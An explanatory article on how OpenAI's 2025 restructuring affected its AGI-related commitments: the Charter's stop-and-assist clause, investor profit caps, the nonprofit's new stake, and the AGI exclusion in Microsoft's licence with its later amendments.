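# What became of OpenAI's AGI pledges after its 2025 restructuring

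## OpenAI's AGI pledges and the structure that first held them

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company behind ChatGPT. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, and since 2019 it has run its business through a for-profit company that the nonprofit controls. In its early years it made several promises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning, roughly, AI that does most paid work better than people do. It promised to stop competing with a safer project that was about to build AGI first and to cap its investors' returns, and it excluded AGI from the licence it gave Microsoft, its main commercial partner. On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned the for-profit into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC ("the PBC"), and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. This change is called the recapitalization in official documents, but most other people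 call it the restructuring. Its effect on each promise depended largely on where OpenAI had made the promise, since some were in signed contracts and others only on a web page.

### The nonprofit and its Charter

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) set out to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, with no need to earn a return. The announcement did not use the term AGI. The founders wrote that nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, but that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. Co-chairs Sam Altman and Elon Musk and a handful of other donors, including Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, committed $1 billion, most of which OpenAI did not expect to spend for years. Donations eventually totaled $130.5 million,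 according to Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees who opposed the later restructuring.

OpenAI's lawyers gave the nonprofit a similarly broad legal purpose. The certificate of incorporation they filed in Delaware on 8 December 2015, as quoted by the claim-checking site Lenz, gives its specific purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. OpenAI soon added AGI to its stated aims. An early version of its website, from when it had 60 full-time staff, gave its mission as building safe AGI and spreading the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. By 2018 it had settled on the wording it still uses: to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity ("the mission"). The nonprofit later added those words to its certificate.

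*Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, a December 2024 OpenAI post, described the new wording as a rephrasing that served the same goal. That seems fair but incomplete, because the difference matters for the pledges. A laboratory can succeed by helping a rival if its mission is that AGI should benefit everyone, but not if its mission is to build AGI itself. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and now OpenAI's president, once made the same distinction: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI."

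OpenAI published the Charter, a one-page statement of principles, in April 2018; The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) covered it on April 10. In the Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition concerns output, so it doesn't require consciousness or understanding, but its terms are open to argument. "Highly autonomous" excludes a tool that a person must steer at each step, but OpenAI didn't specify how much steering is too much. "Most" could mean most occupations, most tasks or most of the wage bill. OpenAI set no test for AGI in the Charter and named nobody to apply one.

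### The 2019 company and its paperwork

Within a year of the Charter, OpenAI had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power it wanted. GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years before, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general. To raise more money, OpenAI announced in March 2019 a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, that could sell stakes to investors and grant them to employees (OpenAI, 2019). The nonprofit transferred some of its assets to the company in exchange for a capped stake of its own, at a price based on an independent valuation, and would also own whatever the company earned beyond the capped returns.

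The nonprofit's board controlled the company through a subsidiary, OpenAI GP LLC, which managed it. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only members without one could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including on payouts. OpenAI later added more legal entities. By September 2025, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, a holding company combined the stakes of the nonprofit, employees and investors, and below it was the capped-profit company, OpenAI Global, LLC, in which Microsoft had a minority economic interest.

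Unusually, every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake", and OpenAI printed the point in a large purple box at the front. One surviving example is OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract of a company through which people held interests in OpenAI's business. The notice on its cover puts the company's duty to the mission and the principles of the Charter ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The company might never make one, and it could put all of its cash flow back into research without owing its members anything. Altman signed as chief executive of the manager, and again for the members under a power of attorney, so the members apparently had little say over the text.

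The notice put a reference to the Charter, a web page, into a contract, but it reads mainly as a waiver. If an investor had complained that OpenAI passed up profits for the sake of the mission, OpenAI could have pointed to the investor's signature. The notice gave the public no right to sue if OpenAI put profits ahead of the mission. OpenAI nevertheless presented the duty to the mission as real. In its tax return for 2023, it described each of its related companies as "legally bound" to pursue the nonprofit's mission, and in 2025 its lawyers were still citing the notice to California's attorney general as evidence that investors had known the terms.

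### The pledges, and what AGI had to do with each

Five commitments from these years bear on AGI:

- The stop-and-assist clause of the Charter. If a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it.
- The profit cap. Each investor could receive only so much, up to 100 times the investment in the first round, and the nonprofit would get the rest.
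- The AGI exclusion. When Microsoft put in $1 billion in 2019 it became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising technology "short of A.G.I.", as Fortune (2019) reported. Its licences and other commercial terms did not extend to AGI itself.
- The nonprofit board's power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, which OpenAI set out on its website in a passage that CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes.
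- The duty to humanity. In the Charter, OpenAI called this its "primary fiduciary duty", a fiduciary duty being a legal obligation to act loyally in someone else's interest.

In May 2023, Altman presented the exclusion to Congress as a safeguard. Right after assuring senators that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, he told them that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern" (*Testimony of Sam Altman Before the US Senate*).

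Some of these pledges are AGI-conditional, meaning that a duty begins, ends or changes when AGI arrives or comes close. The stop-and-assist clause takes effect only when another project gets close to AGI. Microsoft's rights would have ended at AGI, and the board had the power to decide when that point had been reached. The profit cap and the duty to humanity applied whether or not AGI had arrived. An investor who had received the maximum would have received no more, even if all the money had come from chatbot subscriptions and AGI was still decades away. AGI was only the reason for having a cap. According to Fortune, OpenAI argued that AGI was certain to be worth many times the capped amount, so most of the value would go to humanity.

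The distinction matters because a pledge conditional on AGI can fail without any change to its wording. People may disagree over whether a system meets the definition, or whoever has the power to trigger the pledge may never use it. A cap avoids both problems, and removing it requires an open amendment. But the reasons for a cap can stop applying. When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would remove the caps, it said they had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not in a world with many AGI companies.

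### Five ways a promise can bind

OpenAI could give a promise force in five ways, and they differ in who can enforce the promise and who can change it.

A public statement is the weakest kind of pledge. The Charter and Altman's assurances about the structure both began as public statements. Outsiders ordinarily cannot sue a company to enforce its stated principles, and OpenAI can rewrite its own without anyone else's consent. It has been open about this. In the 2019 announcement it said it was committed to the mission "legally and personally", but also that it might update how it carried the mission out as the world changed. Altman published new principles in April 2026, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) contrasted with the Charter. OpenAI's *Our principles* includes adaptability, meaning that OpenAI must be "prepared to update our positions as we learn more".

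A private contract is more binding, but only on the parties to it. The profit caps, the Microsoft terms and the notice in the purple box were all of this type. The parties can enforce such a contract in court, but they can also agree to change it at any time, usually without telling anyone else. OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote theirs in October 2025 and again in 2026, when, in the view of the software developer Simon Willison, they ended the AGI clause altogether. Outsiders may not even be able to read the contract. OpenAI, for example, never published the full operating agreement of its capped-profit company.

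Charity law applies to OpenAI regardless of what it promises. A nonprofit's directors must serve the purpose in its certificate, and the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated, and California, where it holds its assets, are the officials who can enforce this duty. The watchdog group Public Citizen pointed out to California's attorney general that he can even seek to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes. OpenAI can, however, change the purpose its directors must serve, and it did so when it replaced the 2015 clause.

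It is less clear how far charity law reaches into the business. Under the 2019 structure the nonprofit managed the for-profit directly, so an attorney general who supervised the nonprofit could in effect supervise the for-profit too. In a follow-up letter of May 2025, Not For Private Gain (2025) argued that a public benefit corporation (PBC) would end this indirect supervision. The nonprofit could choose the new company's directors, but they would owe their duties to the company, and an attorney general has no direct authority over a decision by them to put profit first. OpenAI's lawyers answered the general worry about control by pointing to the nonprofit's power to remove any PBC director at any time, for any reason. Not For Private Gain made the good point in reply that replacement directors would inherit the same legal duties and might feel bound to make the same choice.

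An agreement with a regulator can close part of the gap. OpenAI has two, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) (the California memorandum) and the Delaware attorney general's Statement of No Objection (the Delaware statement). Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions across the two. The parties to the California memorandum are the attorney general and the nonprofit. Either can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. This makes it far more binding than a pledge on a web page, but a future attorney general and OpenAI could still agree to drop it without a public vote.

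The last way is the certificate of incorporation, a corporation's founding legal document. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit corporation with ordinary stockholders whose certificate also names a public benefit, which for OpenAI is the mission. Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance that benefit, the interests of the people the company materially affects, and the stockholders' financial interests. This is a weaker requirement than the one in the purple box, which put the mission first. On safety and security issues, however, the certificate of OpenAI's PBC requires directors to consider only the mission.

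Only stockholders with a significant holding can sue over a PBC's public benefit. According to Not For Private Gain, there was no reported case of one doing so as of May 2025, more than a decade after Delaware created the form. At OpenAI, the nonprofit is the obvious candidate to bring such a suit. It holds the PBC's Class N shares, which carry the sole power to appoint directors. As long as it keeps them, the PBC needs its written approval to change the article on public benefit. The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of mission.

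Before October 2025, the five pledges were spread across these forms. The table includes the attorneys general based on the critics' reading of charity law. OpenAI disputed many of the conclusions its critics drew from that law, including the claim that it had breached a charitable trust.

| Pledge | Where it sat before October 2025 | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-assist clause | Public statement, which private contracts ranked above profit | The nonprofit, and the attorneys general through it |
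| Profit cap | Private contracts with investors | The nonprofit, which owned the excess |
| AGI exclusion | Private contract with Microsoft | OpenAI |
| Board's power to decide on AGI | Public statement, with effect through the Microsoft contract | The nonprofit's board, by using the power |
| Duty to humanity | Public statement, and charity law for the nonprofit's directors | The attorneys general |

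### How the restructuring unfolded

- September 2024: News broke that Altman planned to remove the nonprofit board's control over the business, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* recounts.
- December 2024: OpenAI announced its plan. A public benefit corporation would run and control the business. The nonprofit would hold shares in it and hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.
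- April 2025: A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general on the 9th to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The Not For Private Gain letter went to both attorneys general on the 17th.
- 5 May 2025: OpenAI reversed the central point, after talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The nonprofit would stay in control. The for-profit would still become a public benefit corporation and the profit caps would still go. OpenAI's lawyers explained ten days later that many investors had turned the company down because of its structure, and that others had made their money conditional on changing it.
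- 27 October 2025: California's attorney general and the nonprofit concluded the California memorandum.
- 28 October 2025: OpenAI completed the restructuring. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, announced it (Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives"). According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit came out with 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft with roughly 27%.

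## The cap on investor returns and what replaced it

The nonprofit's 26% stake replaced its two earlier claims on OpenAI's profits: a small capped share, and everything left over once all investors and employees had received their maximum. The leftover profits would have been worth nothing if OpenAI had done only moderately well, but possibly trillions of dollars if it had built AGI and profited from it.

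### How the cap worked

OpenAI negotiated each investor's profit cap in advance, as it explained when it announced the capped-profit company in 2019. Returns were capped at 100 times the investment for the first round, whose investors included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation. OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples as it made progress and the risk fell. By 2021 Altman was saying the cap was "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*.

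Microsoft, which was not in the first round, got a limit of about that size. It could receive up to $92 billion on a planned investment of $13 billion, or about seven times its money, according to documents that Fortune (2023) saw in January 2023, when Microsoft was about to invest the last $10 billion. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that evidence confirmed both figures in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission.

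The order of payment mattered as well as the limits. The same documents set out part of it, and Fortune (2023) also relayed an account by the news site Semafor. Together they describe what would happen once OpenAI made a profit:

1. The "first close partners", possibly OpenAI's earliest investors, would get back the money they had put in.
2. Microsoft would take 75% of profits until it had recovered its own investment.
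3. Microsoft would then take 49%, other investors another 49% and the nonprofit 2%, each up to its limit.
4. Once OpenAI had paid investors and employees all it owed them, Fortune (2023) reported, the rest would stay with OpenAI, under the nonprofit's control.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated that under the 2023 agreement OpenAI would have had to pay out $275 billion before everyone reached their cap. The nonprofit's capped share was $6.08 billion, which was 2.2% of the total and about a fifteenth of Microsoft's share. The nonprofit's cap was exactly 100 times $60.8 million, the agreement's valuation of the intellectual property the nonprofit had contributed. So the nonprofit apparently got the same multiple as the first-round investors, and its share was small because that valuation was small.

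Some people at Microsoft thought the caps were too high to matter. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, wrote in a July 2019 email that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", according to court filings reported by GeekWire. Her view was reasonable in 2019, but by October 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion, well above the caps' $275 billion total.

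### A cap that grew by 20% a year

In January 2023 The Information reported that OpenAI would replace its fixed cap on investor returns with one that could grow by 20% a year, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023). Later reports gave 2025 as the starting date. OpenAI did not acknowledge the change at the time.

The reports were right, at least about Microsoft. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about a January 2023 memo to the company's board. According to GeekWire, a footnote in the memo showed a 20% annual increase starting in 2025. Luciano-Adams adds that the $92 billion would also rise with inflation. Schizer described the increases as applying to investors in general and said they would come out of the nonprofit's residual.

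A cap that grows 20% a year doubles after about four increases and is six times as large after ten. Microsoft's $92 billion would have become about $190 billion after four increases, and the $275 billion total would have reached almost $1 trillion after seven, in 2031. A cap growing this fast resembles a debt with a high interest rate more than a maximum. The nonprofit would have collected the excess only if OpenAI's profits had outgrown the limits. It is unclear whether the increase applied to the whole limit or only to the part that OpenAI had not yet paid, which would make a large difference once payments began.

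OpenAI kept most of these terms private. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* complained that OpenAI still had not disclosed the details of the caps then in force, and that nobody could fully assess the nonprofit's new stake without those details. The trial figures describe the 2023 agreement and leave out whatever limits OpenAI agreed with people who invested in 2024 and 2025. They also do not show whether the nonprofit's own $6.08 billion would have grown too.

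### Why AGI justified the cap, and why Altman dropped it

OpenAI justified the cap by how much money AGI might make. Brockman wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world". Altman said that OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning everything that civilization could ever reach, and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter, quotes both men. On this reasoning, the cap would affect investors only if OpenAI made an extraordinary amount of money, most of which would then go to the public.

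In May 2025, Altman said OpenAI would drop the cap on investor returns because it no longer made sense "in a world of many great AGI companies". The company would move instead to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock".

This argument is weak as stated. If many companies build AGI and compete away one another's profits, OpenAI will never reach its caps, so keeping them would cost investors nothing. Competition makes the caps less likely to take effect, but that is not a reason to remove them. Obsolete concluded that investors wanted the caps gone because they now saw a real chance of reaching them.

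Competition for capital is a better reason for removing the cap. An investor who can buy uncapped shares in a rival has little reason to accept a cap at OpenAI, and OpenAI's lawyers said its structure had put many investors off. According to court filings reported by GeekWire, a financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on the restructuring closing by the end of 2025. Only the first round had a cap of 100 times the investment, which Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued "does not really constrain" fundraising. A cap of seven times deters investors much more, especially those buying in when the company is already worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

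This explains why new investors would get uncapped shares, but not why OpenAI lifted the limits on money it had already received. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz raised this objection in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. Microsoft had invested its $13 billion on capped terms, and the 2025 deal removed those caps.

Microsoft most likely received uncapped shares because it could block the deal. Under the 2019 partnership agreement, major decisions needed approval from the investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had put in 85% of it. One of its executives testified that this requirement covered the change to a public benefit corporation. Microsoft also gave up rights in the deal, such as first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud business, so the uncapped shares were part of a wider trade. Even so, part of what the nonprofit gave up went to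 Microsoft, which had already agreed to a capped return.

### What the nonprofit received instead

Since the restructuring, investors, employees and the nonprofit have all held stock with no cap on returns. At the start of the year, press reports put the nonprofit's expected stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculates as 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. In September, Taylor's *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* promised a stake of more than $100 billion, and at closing the stake was worth $130 billion.

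The $130 billion figure is based on the $500 billion valuation that investors accepted. Bankers' estimates of OpenAI's worth were lower. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. On Morgan Stanley's numbers, a 26% stake would have been worth $32 billion to $46 billion.

The nonprofit also received a warrant, which is a right to obtain more shares later if the company meets a target. OpenAI said the nonprofit will get "significant additional equity" if the share price "increases greater than tenfold after 15 years", but did not say how many shares. This wording could mean that the price must be ten times higher when the 15 years end, or that it only has to reach that level at some point during them. Not For Private Gain and Obsolete both read it the second way. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires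 growth of nearly 17% a year. The Information, citing a person involved in the talks, reported that the warrant could bring in shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company were valued at $5 trillion.

The stake has since gained value. OpenAI representatives testified in 2026 that it was approaching $200 billion, and Not For Private Gain (2026) still used roughly that figure in September. Investors had valued the whole company at about $852 billion at the end of March, according to Techzine's *Microsoft expected a $92B return on its OpenAI deal*, which would make a 26% stake worth $222 billion. The lower figure suggests that new shares have diluted the nonprofit's stake to perhaps 23%, but it is too rough to be sure, and press coverage of the trial still gave 26%.

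More dilution is likely. SoftBank's round alone cut Microsoft's stake from 32.5% to 27%, and OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. OpenAI has also proposed that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5% stake, without saying where its own 5% would come from. If it issued new shares, a 26% holding would shrink to 24.7%. If the nonprofit supplied the full 5%, it would lose about a fifth of its stake. The nonprofit's power to appoint directors comes from its separate Class N shares, so such dilution would reduce its wealth but not its formal control.

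### A worked comparison

A simple example shows when the exchange was good for the nonprofit. It is illustrative, and the numbers are not a forecast. Let V be the total value that OpenAI eventually produces for its owners, and C the sum of all the caps. The nonprofit then receives:

- Old terms: 0.02 × min(V, C) + max(0, V − C)
- New terms: 0.26 × V, before the warrant

The old formula gives the nonprofit 2% of the value up to the caps and all of the value above them. In the table, C is $1 trillion, about what the 2023 caps would have been in 2031 after seven 20% increases.

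| Total value (V) | Nonprofit's share, old terms | Nonprofit's share, new terms |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1.32 trillion | about $340 billion | about $340 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.02 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With these formulas, the break-even valuation is always about 1.32 times C. If C had still been the $275 billion of the 2023 agreement, break-even would have been $364 billion, which OpenAI had already passed when the deal closed. At the closing valuation of $500 billion, the new terms were better for the nonprofit only if C was more than about $378 billion. That is plausible given the annual increase and two more years of fundraising, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI has not published C.

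Even this comparison makes the new terms look better than they were, because a valuation averages over good and bad outcomes, and the old claim paid mainly in the very good ones. If C is still $1 trillion and OpenAI is certain to produce $0.5 trillion, the old claim is worth $10 billion. If OpenAI instead has a 10% chance of producing $5 trillion and a 90% chance of producing nothing, the average is still $0.5 trillion, but the old claim is worth $402 billion on average. The 26% stake is worth $130 billion on average in both cases. So the more of OpenAI's value comes from a small chance of enormous success, the worse the exchange was for the nonprofit.

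The example counts a dollar in 2045 the same as a dollar today. It holds C fixed, although the caps were rising, and leaves out both the dilution of the 26% and the value of controlling the company. Most importantly, it assumes that V would be the same under either structure. OpenAI would dispute this, since it argued that it could not raise enough money with the caps in place. A reader replying to Mowshowitz argued that without a normal structure, all of OpenAI would be worth less than the 26% stake.

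That could be true, but in the bottom row's scenario, removing the caps would have to more than double OpenAI's eventual value for the nonprofit to come out ahead. The old terms would have given the nonprofit the same $1.3 trillion at a V of only $2.28 trillion.

### Whether the nonprofit got a fair price

Critics say the public lost out in the outcomes the cap was meant for. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, wrote that OpenAI "may be one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history" from the public's perspective. Mowshowitz put the loss at more than $250 billion and thought a case could be made for over $500 billion. The higher figure cannot be right at the closing valuation of $500 billion. As he notes in a correction, that valuation already included the nonprofit's interest, so the nonprofit could have lost at most the other 74%, or $370 billion. A loss of over $500 billion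 would require a valuation closer to the $1 trillion at which he expected OpenAI to go public.

Obsolete produced a more extreme estimate, using the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions about AGI to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. At that valuation, Microsoft's capped return would have been under 1% of the total. Mowshowitz, himself a critic of the deal, called the calculation "deeply silly".

The critics are right about the extreme outcomes, though, even without such numbers. At $5 trillion, the gap between the old and new terms in the example is $2.7 trillion, and a warrant worth hundreds of billions would close only a fraction of it. But the critics treat the old claim as more secure than it was. The caps were private contracts, and the 2023 agreement had already given Microsoft a cap that grew by 20% a year, at the nonprofit's expense and without any public announcement. The nonprofit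 could have agreed to similar changes later.

At trial, experts disagreed over the earlier terms. Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution had really been 15 times as important as the nonprofit's. Nadella answered such questions by telling the jury that Microsoft's return could just as well have been zero and that its investments "worked out well because we took the risk", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). John Coates, a Harvard law professor testifying for OpenAI, rejected Schizer's view that the nonprofit had been treated unfairly and said that some of Schizer's opinions lacked quantitative analysis, Local News Matters reported. The judge adopted the jury's advisory verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. California's attorney general relied on the nonprofit board's own statement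 that the exchange was fair.

OpenAI's defenders reply that the nonprofit now has money it can use. Its old claim would have paid little or nothing until OpenAI had turned a profit and paid back its investors, and in October 2025 OpenAI was expecting to burn through $115 billion by the end of 2029. Altman said the nonprofit could now spend "relatively quickly, unlike before", and the nonprofit announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", meaning work that helps society cope with AI. When the deal closed, Fortune reported Taylor's argument that the stake would grow with the company.

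Another argument for early money is that, as OpenAI warned investors, it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". If so, $130 billion before AGI could do more good than trillions afterwards. Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, accepts that being able to spend sooner is a real benefit.

So far the nonprofit has made little use of its stake. It hired its first full-time staff in March 2026, five months after the restructuring, and announced that it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That is about 0.5% of the stake, while the law would require a private foundation to pay out 5%. Altman has said that he expects OpenAI to have an internal system that he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, nearly all of the money will still be unspent when AGI arrives. The money is also less certain than the defence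 implies, because almost all of it is stock in a single company that has yet to go public, and its value could fall a long way before the nonprofit sells.

Not For Private Gain argued that the warrant's 15-year deadline gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed where the public might need caution, and that this could bias its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release. The warrant does create this incentive, but so did the old terms. With $275 billion in caps growing at 20% a year, the first year of delay would have added $55 billion to the returns due before the nonprofit's. How much the warrant adds to the incentive depends on wording that OpenAI has not published. If the test is the share price at the end of the 15 years, holding back one model for a few months would hardly affect it. If any day within the 15 years counts, a delay near the deadline could cost the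 nonprofit hundreds of billions of dollars.

The committee is supposed to consider only the mission, not shareholder returns. But the nonprofit is a shareholder and spends its returns on the mission, so a director who wanted to release a model sooner could argue that the nonprofit's returns from it would also serve the mission.

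## Contracts that turned on reaching AGI: Microsoft and Amazon

The AGI exclusion limited which of OpenAI's technology Microsoft could use, in addition to the profit cap on how much money Microsoft could take out of OpenAI. The two companies agreed on the exclusion in 2019. They dropped its central part on 28 October 2025, the day of the restructuring, and most of the rest in April 2026.

### What Microsoft's licence left out

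In July 2019, OpenAI presented licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft as a way to pay for computing power without becoming a product company. It thought that building something to sell, the obvious way to raise the money, would mean changing its focus.

OpenAI later wrote on its website that its board "determines when we've attained AGI" and that an AGI system is "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). IP, or intellectual property, here means rights to models, code and research methods. So if the nonprofit's board judged an OpenAI system to be AGI, Microsoft would have no right to put that system in its own products or sell access to it, and the nonprofit would decide what to do with it.

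It is less clear what would have happened to the older models. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, says Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would become "null and void" at AGI, which suggests that Microsoft would have lost its rights to the older models too. OpenAI's own wording is narrower and excludes only the AGI system. The difference would have mattered a great deal to Microsoft, which uses OpenAI's models in its Copilot assistant and Bing search engine. Under OpenAI's wording, both could have kept running on the last model before AGI.

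The exclusion and the profit cap each limited gains that the other did not. The cap would at some point have ended Microsoft's payments from OpenAI, but without the exclusion Microsoft could still have used AGI in its own businesses, whose profits were not capped. If there had been no cap, Microsoft would have lost the use of AGI but kept an unlimited share of what OpenAI earned from it. In a 2023 piece that Willison quotes, the columnist Matt Levine imagined both terms taking effect, with OpenAI's board paying the investors their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to running a superintelligence for humanity. The investors could do nothing about it because they had agreed to those terms.

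### Who could declare AGI, and by what test

The power to declare AGI was useful to OpenAI even if the board never exercised it. Fortune (2025) described it as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights, and reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI, but the technology commentator M.G. Siegler wrote that the board would decide in consultation with Microsoft.

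Siegler called the arrangement a huge conflict of interest. That is fair, since the nonprofit's board would have decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and declaring that it had could have freed OpenAI from its largest partner. But the board also had good reasons not to declare AGI. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for several years, so a declaration would have started a fight with the company that ran its computers.

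The 2019 contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's trial. It runs to 36 pages and repeats the Charter's definition of AGI almost word for word, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The definition was already vague in the Charter, and the vagueness mattered more in a contract. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks whether anyone could measure if a system met the definition before it was in use, or when legal and ethical concerns had slowed its adoption. A system might be able to do most jobs but be used for very few of them.

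The companies apparently tried to fix this with a profit threshold. In December 2024 The Information reported the terms of their 2023 agreement, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, which was about $100 billion. The Decoder describes the profit test as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have had to meet both.

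The report is fairly strong evidence because it rests on documents and the sum fits the $92 billion limit on Microsoft's return that came out at the trial. The contract with the Charter-style definition dates from 2019, so it is not evidence for or against a test that the companies added four years later.

If the report is right, the profit test made the exclusion more like a repayment term than a safeguard, because Microsoft would have lost access to new technology only when OpenAI was able to pay it in full. A system that did most human work would still fail the test if competition had pushed its price down to the cost of running it. And if the test followed the caps instead of a fixed sum, the 20% annual increases that began in 2025 would also have raised the profit required for AGI, from $100 billion to about $207 billion after four increases.

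The test also depended on "the ability to generate" profits, so applying it required a forecast. OpenAI did not expect an annual profit before 2029. It could have argued that a system had this ability years before the profits came in, and Microsoft could have argued that the system did not.

The Information also reported, citing a source, that Microsoft would get access to whatever OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. That would weaken the exclusion further, but it conflicts with what OpenAI's website said at the time. It also fits badly with the October 2025 announcement, in which the companies wrote that Microsoft's rights "now" included models built after AGI. The word "now" suggests that the rights hadn't included those models before.

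### October 2025: Microsoft's rights outlast AGI

On the day of the restructuring, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft published a summary of a new agreement. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and cover models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that the companies did not describe. This ended the main effect of the exclusion. If OpenAI built and released AGI in 2027, Microsoft could use it for at least five years.

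Reaching AGI would still have changed three things:

- **Exclusivity.** Microsoft's exclusive IP rights, and its exclusive right to host OpenAI's API (the interface through which other companies' software calls the models), lasted until AGI.
- **Revenue share.** OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until a panel of experts verified AGI.
- **Research IP.** Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential development methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

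The research term preserved a small part of the old exclusion. The companies defined research IP to include models meant only for internal use or research. So if OpenAI built AGI and kept it inside the company, Microsoft would apparently have lost its rights to it once the panel verified it. If OpenAI then turned the system into a product, Microsoft would have regained those rights through 2032. Research IP did not include model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), model architecture or the code for running and fine-tuning models, and Microsoft kept its rights to these.

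The panel meant that OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but the panel would decide whether to verify it. This protected Microsoft, because OpenAI had a lot to gain from declaring AGI early. It could stop paying Microsoft and start selling through other clouds. The panel did much less for the public, since it had no announced power to act if OpenAI built AGI and said nothing. The companies also wrote that "OpenAI" would declare AGI, without mentioning the nonprofit's board.

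OpenAI and Microsoft did not announce who would sit on the panel, who would choose its members or what standard it would apply. Siegler thought the decision at least had a better structure now, but asked who was on the panel and how it could define AGI when nobody else could. The Decoder complained that the companies with the most at stake were still making the decision.

Microsoft was in a strong position because it could block the restructuring. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem — and Microsoft just made it worse*, OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if the change did not go through by New Year's Eve. Microsoft also won the right to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners, and to use OpenAI's IP to do so, although OpenAI had meant in 2019 to keep AGI out of Microsoft's hands. Models that Microsoft built with that IP before anyone declared AGI had to stay within limits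 on computing power, but the companies set those limits well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

### From "unchanged" to amended in two months

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced a large investment from Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the news changed nothing between them (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft kept its exclusive licence and its revenue share. The companies added that they had not changed the contract's definition of AGI or the procedure for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it.

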